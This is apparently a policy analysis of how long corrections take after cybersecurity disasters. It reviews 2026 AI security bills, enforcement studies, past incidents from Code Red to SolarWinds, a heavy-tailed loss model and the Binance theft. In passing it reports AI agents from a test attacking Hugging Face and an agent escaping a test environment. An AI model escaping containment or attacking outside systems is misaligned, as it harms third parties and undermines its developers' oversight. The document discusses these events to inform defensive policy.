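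In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect the weights of unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they chose not to describe, so the scores probably understate what they did. But an outsider couldn't tell those companies from the ones that had done nothing, and the new accord will have the same problem unless the auditors publish something.

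### Laws in the states and bills in Congress

California has gone further than the federal government. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased models. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, so they can reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes two other laws that California enacted in September 2026. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models by 1 January 2028. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, two years after the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor.

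In Congress, members began proposing federal security rules within ten days of the Hugging Face attack. None of the proposals has become law.

| Proposal | Made public in 2026 | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July | Require a means of shutting down the most powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency | Introduced in the House |
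| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 3 September | Have NIST write security standards for AI agents within a year | Introduced in the House |
| Senate safety bill (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | 10 September | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Talks stalled in late September |

The Kill Switch Act has the harshest penalties. Roll Call reports fines of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order. The Stop Rogue AI Act is much milder. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), its standards for tamper-proof logs and lists of the agents an organisation runs would be voluntary for most organisations and would mainly put pressure on companies bidding for federal contracts. Several security companies support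 the bill, but they have a commercial interest in it because they would sell the tools.

The Senate draft would have been the broadest. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could weaken regulation in the short run, because California's rules already apply and a federal duty would have little effect until someone defined "reasonable". By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

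All of these proposals, like the Hawley and Murphy bill, lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The new Democratic majorities should make committee votes easier to get, and OpenAI has been lobbying for mandatory national requirements. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A modest bill like Gottheimer and Lawler's probably has the best chance, perhaps as part of a larger law that the president wants to sign. If it passed in June 2027, NIST's standards would be due in June 2028.

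### What studies of enforcement have found

It is hard to measure whether penalties improve security. Outsiders can rarely see a company's security, and the companies regulators fine have usually just had a breach, which would have led them to improve anyway. The best studies of the GDPR therefore look at conduct researchers can observe.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare EU companies with similar US companies before and after the GDPR took effect. It estimated that the law led EU companies to store 26% less data. This probably reduced the harm from breaches, because thieves can't take data that a company doesn't store. The estimate doesn't show whether companies protected the data they kept any better.

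The effect can also fade. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR's deadline, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. Regulators had not yet imposed a very large fine, and companies may have decided they had overestimated the risk.

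That would have been a rational response. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion is deciding whether to buy a safeguard that costs €10 million a year. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million. If it expects a 5% chance of a fine each year, and expects the regulator to impose a tenth of the maximum, skipping the safeguard would cost it an average of €3 million a year in fines, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer would do better to buy the safeguard if the chance of a fine rose to 20%, or if it expected the regulator to impose half of the maximum.

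FTC orders apply to one company at a time, so the evidence on whether they work comes mostly from individual cases, some of them discouraging. Twitter came under a 20-year security order in 2011, after hackers twice gained administrative control of its systems. In July 2020 attackers tricked employees into giving them their passwords and took over the accounts of Barack Obama and other famous people. The order didn't prevent this fairly simple attack, though Twitter might have suffered more like it without the order.

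The outside assessments may be part of the trouble. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, found in a 2018 paper that these were often not real audits, because the assessor could rely on the company's own statements. Facebook's assessor judged its privacy controls effective for 2015 to 2017, although Facebook learned in that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. The auditors AI companies hire under the White House accord could easily have the same weakness, since the companies will choose and pay them.

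Compulsory security spending may also achieve less than voluntary spending. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied 2,386 US healthcare organisations in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014). Organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested afterwards, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. Organisations acting under a rule may buy what satisfies an inspector rather than what they need most. The study wasn't an experiment, though, so the difference may arise because organisations that invest voluntarily are better run.

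The strongest evidence that regulators can change conduct comes from workplace safety. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't, and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. AI inspections may not work as well, because AI inspectors know much less about what to look for than safety inspectors, who can recognize hazards such as an unguarded saw. A government could find out by choosing at random which deployers of AI agents to inspect first.

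### Rules written after a crisis

Rules written in response to one incident may prevent only a repeat of that incident. In December 2001 a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, and US airports later required passengers to take off their shoes at security, a rule that lasted 19 years. In 2009 another man hid explosives in his underwear, where a shoe check would not have found them.

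A version of this objection applies to the Kill Switch Act, which might not have stopped even the attack that brought it to prominence. OpenAI could already switch off its models, but its staff misjudged the early alerts, and then nobody knew for a week whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security couldn't have ordered a shutdown without knowing which company to call. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill deals more directly with what went wrong, since it aims to make agents traceable to whoever runs them. The power to order a shutdown would matter more if a company knew about the danger and refused to act.

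Legislators in a hurry can also adopt rules that have little to do with the crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano argued that the US Congress did this after the energy company Enron collapsed. She wrote that it picked up proposals already in circulation, although the available research gave little reason to expect several of them to work. She later recommended that laws passed in a crisis expire after a few years unless legislators renew them.

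John Coffee, another law professor, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis is often the only time reform can pass, because companies lobby all the time while the public pays attention only briefly. If crisis laws expired automatically, he argued, the industry would get a second chance to defeat them after the public had lost interest.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill supports Coffee's point and suggests how to answer Romano's. Bills on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months. The act required tankers to have double hulls, in response to that sort of accident, but it also made companies plan for other kinds of spills and pay more of the cost. Years of earlier work had given legislators a broader bill to pass. Even so, the act let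 the last single-hulled tankers operate in US waters until 2015.

Some of that preparation existed for AI in July 2026. A bill that would make frontier developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days had reached the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began more than two weeks later, and even the publicity that followed didn't get the bill passed. The Senate talks owed more to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive. By 16 September, about nine weeks after it opened, the window for legislating before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according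 to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

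## How long correction took after earlier software disasters

Congress has rarely passed a security law within nine weeks of an attack, so five earlier disasters give a better idea of how long correction takes. In the table, the warning date is when someone who could have acted had clear evidence of the weakness. The end date is when a fix reached ordinary users by default or a binding rule took effect. Using a rule's start date can understate the lag, because companies may take months to comply.

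| Disaster | Clear warning | Loss became public | First response | Fix or rule took effect | Months from warning | Months from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows worms | June 2001 | July 2001 | July 2001 | August 2004 | 38 | 37 |
| Mirai (California's law) | March 2013 | October 2016 | October 2016 | January 2020 | 82 | 39 |
| Mirai (UK law) | March 2013 | October 2016 | October 2016 | April 2024 | 133 | 90 |
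| Equifax | March 2017 | September 2017 | September 2017 | November 2018 | 20 | 14 |
| SolarWinds | May 2020 | December 2020 | December 2020 | June 2024 | 49 | 42 |
| Colonial Pipeline | February 2020 | May 2021 | May 2021 | July 2021 | 17 | 2 |

### The Windows worms and Microsoft's overhaul

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 18 June, and two federal centres issued a joint warning the next day, according to International Information Programs. Too few owners installed the patch. In *Information Security*, his testimony to Congress, Rhodes (2001) reported that the worm infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours on 19 July, and cited an estimated cost of over $2.4 billion.

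Microsoft at first told customers to install the patch. After a second worm, Nimda, struck in September, Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. It complained that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly" (Redmond Channel Partner, *Gartner*, 2001). The advice was a serious commercial threat to Microsoft because the rival Apache server was free and already more popular. Within about two weeks, the Windows division was reviewing its security tools and calling important customers, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001).

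On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told every Microsoft employee that security was now a top priority. eWeek reported that the company took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training in February and delayed a server product in March. Engineers began to work out how someone might attack each product before they wrote it, and a separate team reviewed the finished product before release.

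The new method seems to have worked. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reported that the version of IIS released in 2003 had needed one security bulletin in two years. Lipner and Howard worked for Microsoft and helped to run the programme, but the bulletins were public, so anyone could check the count.

Improvements to new software did not protect copies already in use. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a database flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and in August the Blaster worm used another flaw, patched less than a month before. Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, was a large part of the remedy. It switched on a firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates, so protection depended much less on whether each owner had read a warning.

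Customers seem to have done the most to bring about the overhaul. Microsoft's licence terms ruled out most claims for damages, and no regulator had ordered the company to change how it wrote Windows. The size of the losses seems a weaker explanation. Rhodes cited an estimate of more than $8 billion for the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, over three times the figure for Code Red, yet Microsoft responded to that virus mainly with an update to its email program. It may have done more in 2001 because large customers could then switch to other products. Managers may also have needed several attacks to see a pattern.

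### Mirai and the cameras nobody fixed

Mirai was a botnet made mostly of home cameras, video recorders and routers. Its software searched the internet for such devices and tried about 60 default username and password combinations. The weakness was already well known. In March 2013, an anonymous researcher had published a survey of the internet that he ran on about 420,000 devices he had broken into in much the same way.

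At its peak, the Mirai botnet controlled about 600,000 devices. On 21 October 2016, attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. People in much of the United States and Europe lost access to Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for several hours. Within days, Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer whose parts were in many of the devices, announced a recall of some webcams.

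The recall covered a small part of the problem, and few other companies had a reason to copy it. A hijacked camera keeps working, so its owner doesn't complain, and the manufacturer loses nothing when someone else's website goes down. Prosecution didn't help much either. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, but they had already published the code, and other criminals kept using it.

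That left correction to legislators. In September 2018 California passed a law, effective January 2020, that requires a connected device to have its own password or make the user set one. The UK's ban on shared default passwords took effect in April 2024. EU security rules for wireless devices applied from August 2025, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties will apply from December 2027, more than eleven years after the attack on Dyn. California's law may have had the widest effect, since a manufacturer has little reason to make a less secure camera for buyers elsewhere. But these laws apply to new products, and older cameras stay in use until their owners replace them.

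The technical fix was trivial, and any competent manufacturer could have made it in 2013. Nearly all the delay was in making someone responsible for it.

### Equifax and SolarWinds

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, also had a fix available. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, published a patch for a critical flaw on 7 March 2017. The US government alerted Equifax the next day, and the company told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but they missed a system that handled consumers' complaints. Attackers began taking data through it in May and eventually had records on about 147 million people. Equifax noticed the breach on 29 July and told the public on 7 September.

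Equifax's chief executive left before the end of the month in which it announced the breach. Most people in the records had never chosen to deal with Equifax and so could not take their business elsewhere, which is why much of the later pressure came from governments. New York already had a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. Eleven days after the announcement, its governor proposed extending the rule to credit bureaus, and the extension took effect in stages from November 2018. The national settlement followed in July 2019. The Federal Trade Commission's more detailed security requirements, which cover credit bureaus and many other financial companies, did not take effect until June 2023.

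SolarWinds made Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then moved deeper into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May, but neither it nor SolarWinds found the cause. The security company FireEye discovered the code in December, while investigating a theft from its own network.

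On 13 December, the day the news broke, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. It could act immediately because it already had the power to issue them emergency orders.

Making suppliers build software more securely took much longer. An executive order in May 2021 aimed to do this through the government's buying power, and suppliers of critical software had to attest to their methods by June 2024, the end of the 42-month lag shown for SolarWinds in the table. Nineteen months later, in January 2026, the White House undid part of this correction by withdrawing the government-wide requirement and letting each agency decide what to ask for.

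The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, was slower still. It sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023, almost three years after the attack became public. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) recounts that a judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024. The SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes that decision to the agency's "discretion", so no court decided the remaining claims. The suit probably made other companies more careful about their public statements, but there is less reason to think it made their software safer.

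### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it shut down its pipeline after criminals locked its office computers and demanded a ransom. They had got in with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that lacked multi-factor authentication. Drivers queued for petrol in several states before Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the government later recovered roughly half of it.

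The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines for about a decade. Three weeks after the shutdown, a binding directive took effect that required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive, in July, required specific protections. The TSA could move this fast because an existing law let it issue security directives without the usual consultation.

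The speed caused problems with the second directive. Operators complained that it prescribed measures that didn't suit their equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote it to specify results and give companies more choice about how to achieve them.

The same attack also led to one of the slowest corrections. Senators responded to SolarWinds and Colonial with a bill requiring cyber incidents to be reported within 24 hours (described at the time by PubKGroup). A version became law in 2022, but its detailed rule was still unfinished in November 2026, five and a half years after the Colonial shutdown. Unlike the TSA's response, which needed no new law, the reporting duty needed a law and then a rule to carry it out.

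The Colonial Pipeline attack is therefore the best argument for giving regulators powers in advance, but it also shows that powers aren't enough. In February 2020 CISA published an alert about a ransomware attack that had closed part of a gas pipeline for two days. The TSA could have issued its directive then, but it waited 15 months, until the Colonial attack had caused queues at petrol stations, as Rehberger's view would predict.

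### What made some cases faster, and whether AI suppliers share it

Microsoft could improve the security of most of the world's personal computers by changing one product. The devices that Mirai infected came from many manufacturers, some of which sold parts under other companies' names. AI looks like both cases, because a few developers supply the strongest models but thousands of deployers decide what their agents may do.

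Large customers can also switch AI models more easily than they could have left Windows, which gives them some of the leverage that Gartner's advice gave IIS users. That leverage is less effective against prompt injection, because every supplier's models are vulnerable to some extent.

A visible loss helps speed correction. The Colonial Pipeline attack was hard to miss, while SolarWinds was espionage that most people didn't notice. But visibility didn't bring quick rules after Mirai. Millions of people lost access to familiar websites, but nobody in the US government had clear authority over the cheap cameras used in the attack. An AI agent that stops a payment system will look more like Colonial, while one that quietly copies customer records will look more like SolarWinds.

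The EU can give orders to the developers of the most capable AI models, but no US agency can require every company that deploys an agent to limit its permissions. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a hearing on 2 December at which members of Congress argued about legal powers over AI. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before adding more, and doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers more aggressively.

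The Colonial Pipeline case supports them in part, since the TSA used existing powers to issue a rule within weeks. But the TSA could order precautions at companies that had done nothing wrong, whereas the Federal Trade Commission mostly has to show that a particular company was deceptive or unfair. Burlison's figure of two or three years is, if anything, optimistic, since the California and SolarWinds rules both took more than three years from the loss. These delays are a good reason to give an agency flexible powers before the next disaster rather than wait to see whether it happens.

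Most of the five disasters had a known and fairly easy fix, which was to install a patch, change a password or turn on multi-factor authentication. Sealing a test environment or removing an agent's unneeded permissions is a similar fix. OpenAI shut down its test a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. That was sooner than any lasting fix in the table, partly because switching off an experiment is easy. SolarWinds more closely resembles prompt injection, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a supplier will keep out a capable foreign intelligence service.

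Five cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, and the dates depend on debatable choices. For example, Rhodes also mentioned the Morris worm, which in 1988 disabled about a tenth of the US computers then on the internet. Counting from that worm would make the Windows lag almost 16 years instead of three.

Like O'Reilly's list of disasters that led to reform, the table leaves out dangers that people dealt with in time, most of which left little public record. One exception is a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 in the system that translates website names into network addresses. It could have let criminals redirect people to fake sites on a huge scale. Kaminsky told the main suppliers privately, and they released patches together on 8 July, before any known attack. Some owners of affected systems were slow to install the patches, but the suppliers had agreed on a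 fix within months, without a disaster or a new law. A table of near-disasters like this one might make correction look much faster.

### Air accidents and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Aviation has a more systematic way of learning from failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of airlines, manufacturers and the regulator. It looks for causes rather than someone to punish. US law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits, but victims can still use its investigators' factual reports as evidence. The board can't issue rules, so it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order changes to every aircraft of a given type.

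Regulators can act very quickly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the next day the FAA grounded similar aircraft until they passed an inspection.

Near-miss reporting in aviation grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. NASA's confidential system for reporting near misses began in 1976. AI developers are in much the same position as United when they find that an agent has escaped from a test and tell only their own staff.

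Collecting safety reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them, and even in aviation, correction slows when it requires a new law. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had earlier come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. Eighteen months after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was still asking Congress to end a standoff between competing safety bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

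Software failures are also harder to investigate than plane crashes. Airliners must carry flight recorders and crashes are rare, while an AI company may not have complete logs and sees suspicious events every day. The company also often bears little of the harm, whereas pilots share their passengers' danger. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers change their methods once they learn what investigators have found.

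The United States tried to copy the model with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021 and which began work in 2022. The board brought together officials and industry experts to review major incidents. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, describes it as loosely modelled on the NTSB, but it was much weaker. It could not compel evidence, and some members worked for companies that competed with those under review. It never produced a report on SolarWinds, although the order that created it had made that its first task.

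In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's online service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in spring 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. About a month later Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security above new features, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. Microsoft had already started a security programme in November 2023, so the board's report wasn't the only cause of these changes, but the timing suggests that it contributed. The episode also suggests that the security habits Microsoft adopted in 2002 had faded.

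In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US phone companies. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources". Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that senators proposed voluntary standards for those companies in September 2026, nearly two years after the hack.

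Nothing equivalent had replaced the board by early December 2026. The White House task force is designing a way to receive AI incident reports, but it isn't an independent investigator. Outside reviews, such as those by METR and Redwood, aren't fully independent either. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that developers control the reviews' scope, terms and timing.

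That bill, from Senator Ed Markey, would create a five-member board with the power to subpoena witnesses. It would study near misses as well as attacks and would not assign legal fault. This would fix the old board's most obvious weakness. But the board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face would count as either. In November, members of both parties proposed another cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Both bills, like the others, face a 3 January deadline.

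## Whether small losses come before large ones

California's law on default passwords took effect 39 months after the Mirai attack. A delay like that does limited harm if no far worse incident happens in the meantime. The chance of one depends on how much losses vary in size.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends partly on losses growing gradually. But if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up most of the total, the loss that makes people act may already be enormous, or an enormous one may arrive while they are still working on the fix.

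### How heavy-tailed cyber losses are

*Cyber Risk* (Barbosa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report, examined more than 170,000 cyber events at about 90,000 companies. Most direct losses were around $0.5 million, but extreme losses could reach at least $2.5 billion. The size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, according to the IMF's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024).

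Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law. If a loss exceeds some amount T, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount H is:

*p = (T ÷ H)^a*

The number a is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. With a = 2, one in 100 losses above $100 million also exceeds $1 billion. With a = 1, it is one in 10, and with a = 0.7, one in five. When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, because sooner or later a loss occurs that is large enough to raise the average again. Real losses are limited by what companies and economies have to lose, but the average of past losses is still a poor guide to future ones.

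Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal records lost in each data breach and estimated the tail index a at about 0.7. The result was much the same for organisations of different types and sizes. It implies that doubling the period raises the total number of stolen records about 2.7-fold, because a longer period gives more chances of a giant breach. Records are an imperfect measure of harm, but estimates based on financial losses are similar. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies, by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell, that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

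*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) uses a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. It fits a curve only to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. Estimates of the tail index from the largest losses were below 1. However, only 3,792 of the events, under 3%, had both a known loss and enough information about the company. Large losses are probably more likely than small ones to become public, which would make the tail look heavier in the database than it is.

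Insurance claims are a useful check because they include incidents that never reach the news. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports on a study of 69,683 claims from 2019 to 2025. Half of the claims by large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. A power law through those two points would have a tail index of about 0.7. Two points can't establish that losses follow a power law, though, and the very largest losses might be rarer than this one implies. But claims also leave out whatever the policy doesn't cover. Cyberwrite, a company that sells risk models to insurers, compared 26 major incidents with these claims and found full losses up to 140 times as large as the top claims.

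A single index for all cyber losses may also hide differences between types of attack. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a heavy tail in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and proposed classifying attacks by how heavy their tails are. A worm, which spreads by itself, could plausibly have a heavier tail than a fraud in which a criminal must deceive each victim separately.

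### NotPetya

NotPetya, malicious software that scrambled computers' data, is the usual reference point for a very large cyber loss. Russian military intelligence distributed it on 27 June 2017 through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically through company networks and soon reached multinationals that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

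A smaller loss did come first. WannaCry, another worm, had spread around the world 46 days earlier through the same flaw in Windows. Estimates of its cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and WannaCry gave companies a strong reason to install it, but many still hadn't finished by late June. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so a company that had responded to WannaCry by installing the patch could still lose much of its network.

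### The chance of a huge loss during correction

A simple model shows how much time a warning leaves. Suppose that correction starts with the first loss above T and takes L years. Losses above T occur at random, r times a year on average. A huge loss, above H, can happen in two ways before correction is complete.

The first loss above T may itself be huge, which has probability p. If it isn't, a huge loss may still arrive during the next L years. Such losses arrive at a rate of r × p per year, so the chance of avoiding them for L years is e^(−rpL), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one huge loss is therefore:

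*1 − (1 − p) × e^(−rpL)*

In this example, T is $100 million, H is $10 billion, r is five a year and L is three years. With a = 0.7, p is about 4%, and there is about a 47% chance of a loss above $10 billion before correction is complete. With a = 1, p is 1% and the chance is about 15%. The table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

| Assumptions | Chance if a = 0.7 | Chance if a = 1 |
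|---|---|---|
| T = $100 million, r = 5, L = 3 years | 47% | 15% |
| Correction takes three months | 9% | 2% |
| One loss above $100 million a year instead of five | 15% | 4% |
| Correction starts only after a $1 billion loss | 56% | 23% |
| Correction starts only after a $1 billion loss, but takes three months | 24% | 11% |
| The rate starts at five a year and doubles every year | 87% | 40% |

These inputs are illustrative. Three years is about how long the Windows and Mirai corrections took, and three months is close to the response time after Colonial Pipeline. Five large losses a year is plausible for cyber incidents of all kinds. In 2025 the victims included the cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit and Coinbase, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Large losses from failures of AI systems have been much rarer so far.

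The time that correction takes and the rate of large losses both make a very large difference. Because the formula multiplies them, cutting the rate to one-fifth would help as much as making correction five times faster. The tail index matters nearly as much, but nobody can choose it directly. Correction time is the easiest of the three for companies and governments to change.

The size of the loss that prompts people to act matters less when they are slow to correct the flaw. If correction takes three years, waiting for a $1 billion loss instead of a $100 million one raises the chance from 47% to only 56%, because most of the danger comes during the three years after the loss. If correction takes three months, waiting for the larger loss raises the chance from 9% to 24%. Rehberger's worry that companies will ignore small warnings therefore matters most for flaws that they could fix quickly.

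The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI. *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that AI has increased the pace and scale of attacks and that businesses are reporting more incidents. More incidents can also slow correction. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes security firms with too many clients to accept new ones. A victim that can't find an investigator will probably take longer to learn how the attacker got in.

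Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a correction has no effect until it is complete, although a partial fix usually helps. It also assumes that large losses arrive independently, although one successful attack can attract imitators. Extending a power law far beyond the data is also risky. For a $200 billion loss, the size that Amodei fears, the first row of the table would become about 8% with a = 0.7 and under 1% with a = 1. No cyberattack has come near that size, so the data can't show which figure is more accurate.

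### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. The previous record was the $1.5 billion that the same group allegedly stole from Bybit in February 2025.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account:

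- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that contained malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with.
- In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that didn't exist, they sent a coding test that contained more malicious software.
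- On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers.

The thieves moved the money in about 20 minutes, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026). That left too little time to organise much of a response, so only limits already in place, such as an hourly cap on withdrawals from the wallets, could have made much difference.

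Smaller warnings came before this loss. The June infection cost Binance little, and the company responded sensibly by the usual standards, but replacing one computer didn't stop the attackers from using what they had learned. The Bybit theft, 20 months before the theft from Binance, had also begun with a compromised developer's computer, at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. Exchanges and thieves both had plenty of time to learn from it.

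Binance has promised to cover customers' losses, so most of the cost of the $6.3 billion theft falls on the company that could have prevented it. By 3 November, other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.5 billion. Binance had by then rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. One would expect a company that bears the cost of its own failure to make these changes, but Binance made them after the theft.

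### How much AI mattered to the theft

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, who thinks the only new element was the use of Binance's own AI tool. The rest of the attack relied on a fake recruiter, malicious files, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and Segal says "none of it required a model".

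Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives AI a larger role, blaming the hack on employees who had an AI system write software from a description. The headline seems too strong, since the attackers first got in through a tampered tool and a fake job interview.

The thieves may also have used AI. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use it to research targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that AI helped. Speed is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can also empty a wallet in minutes.

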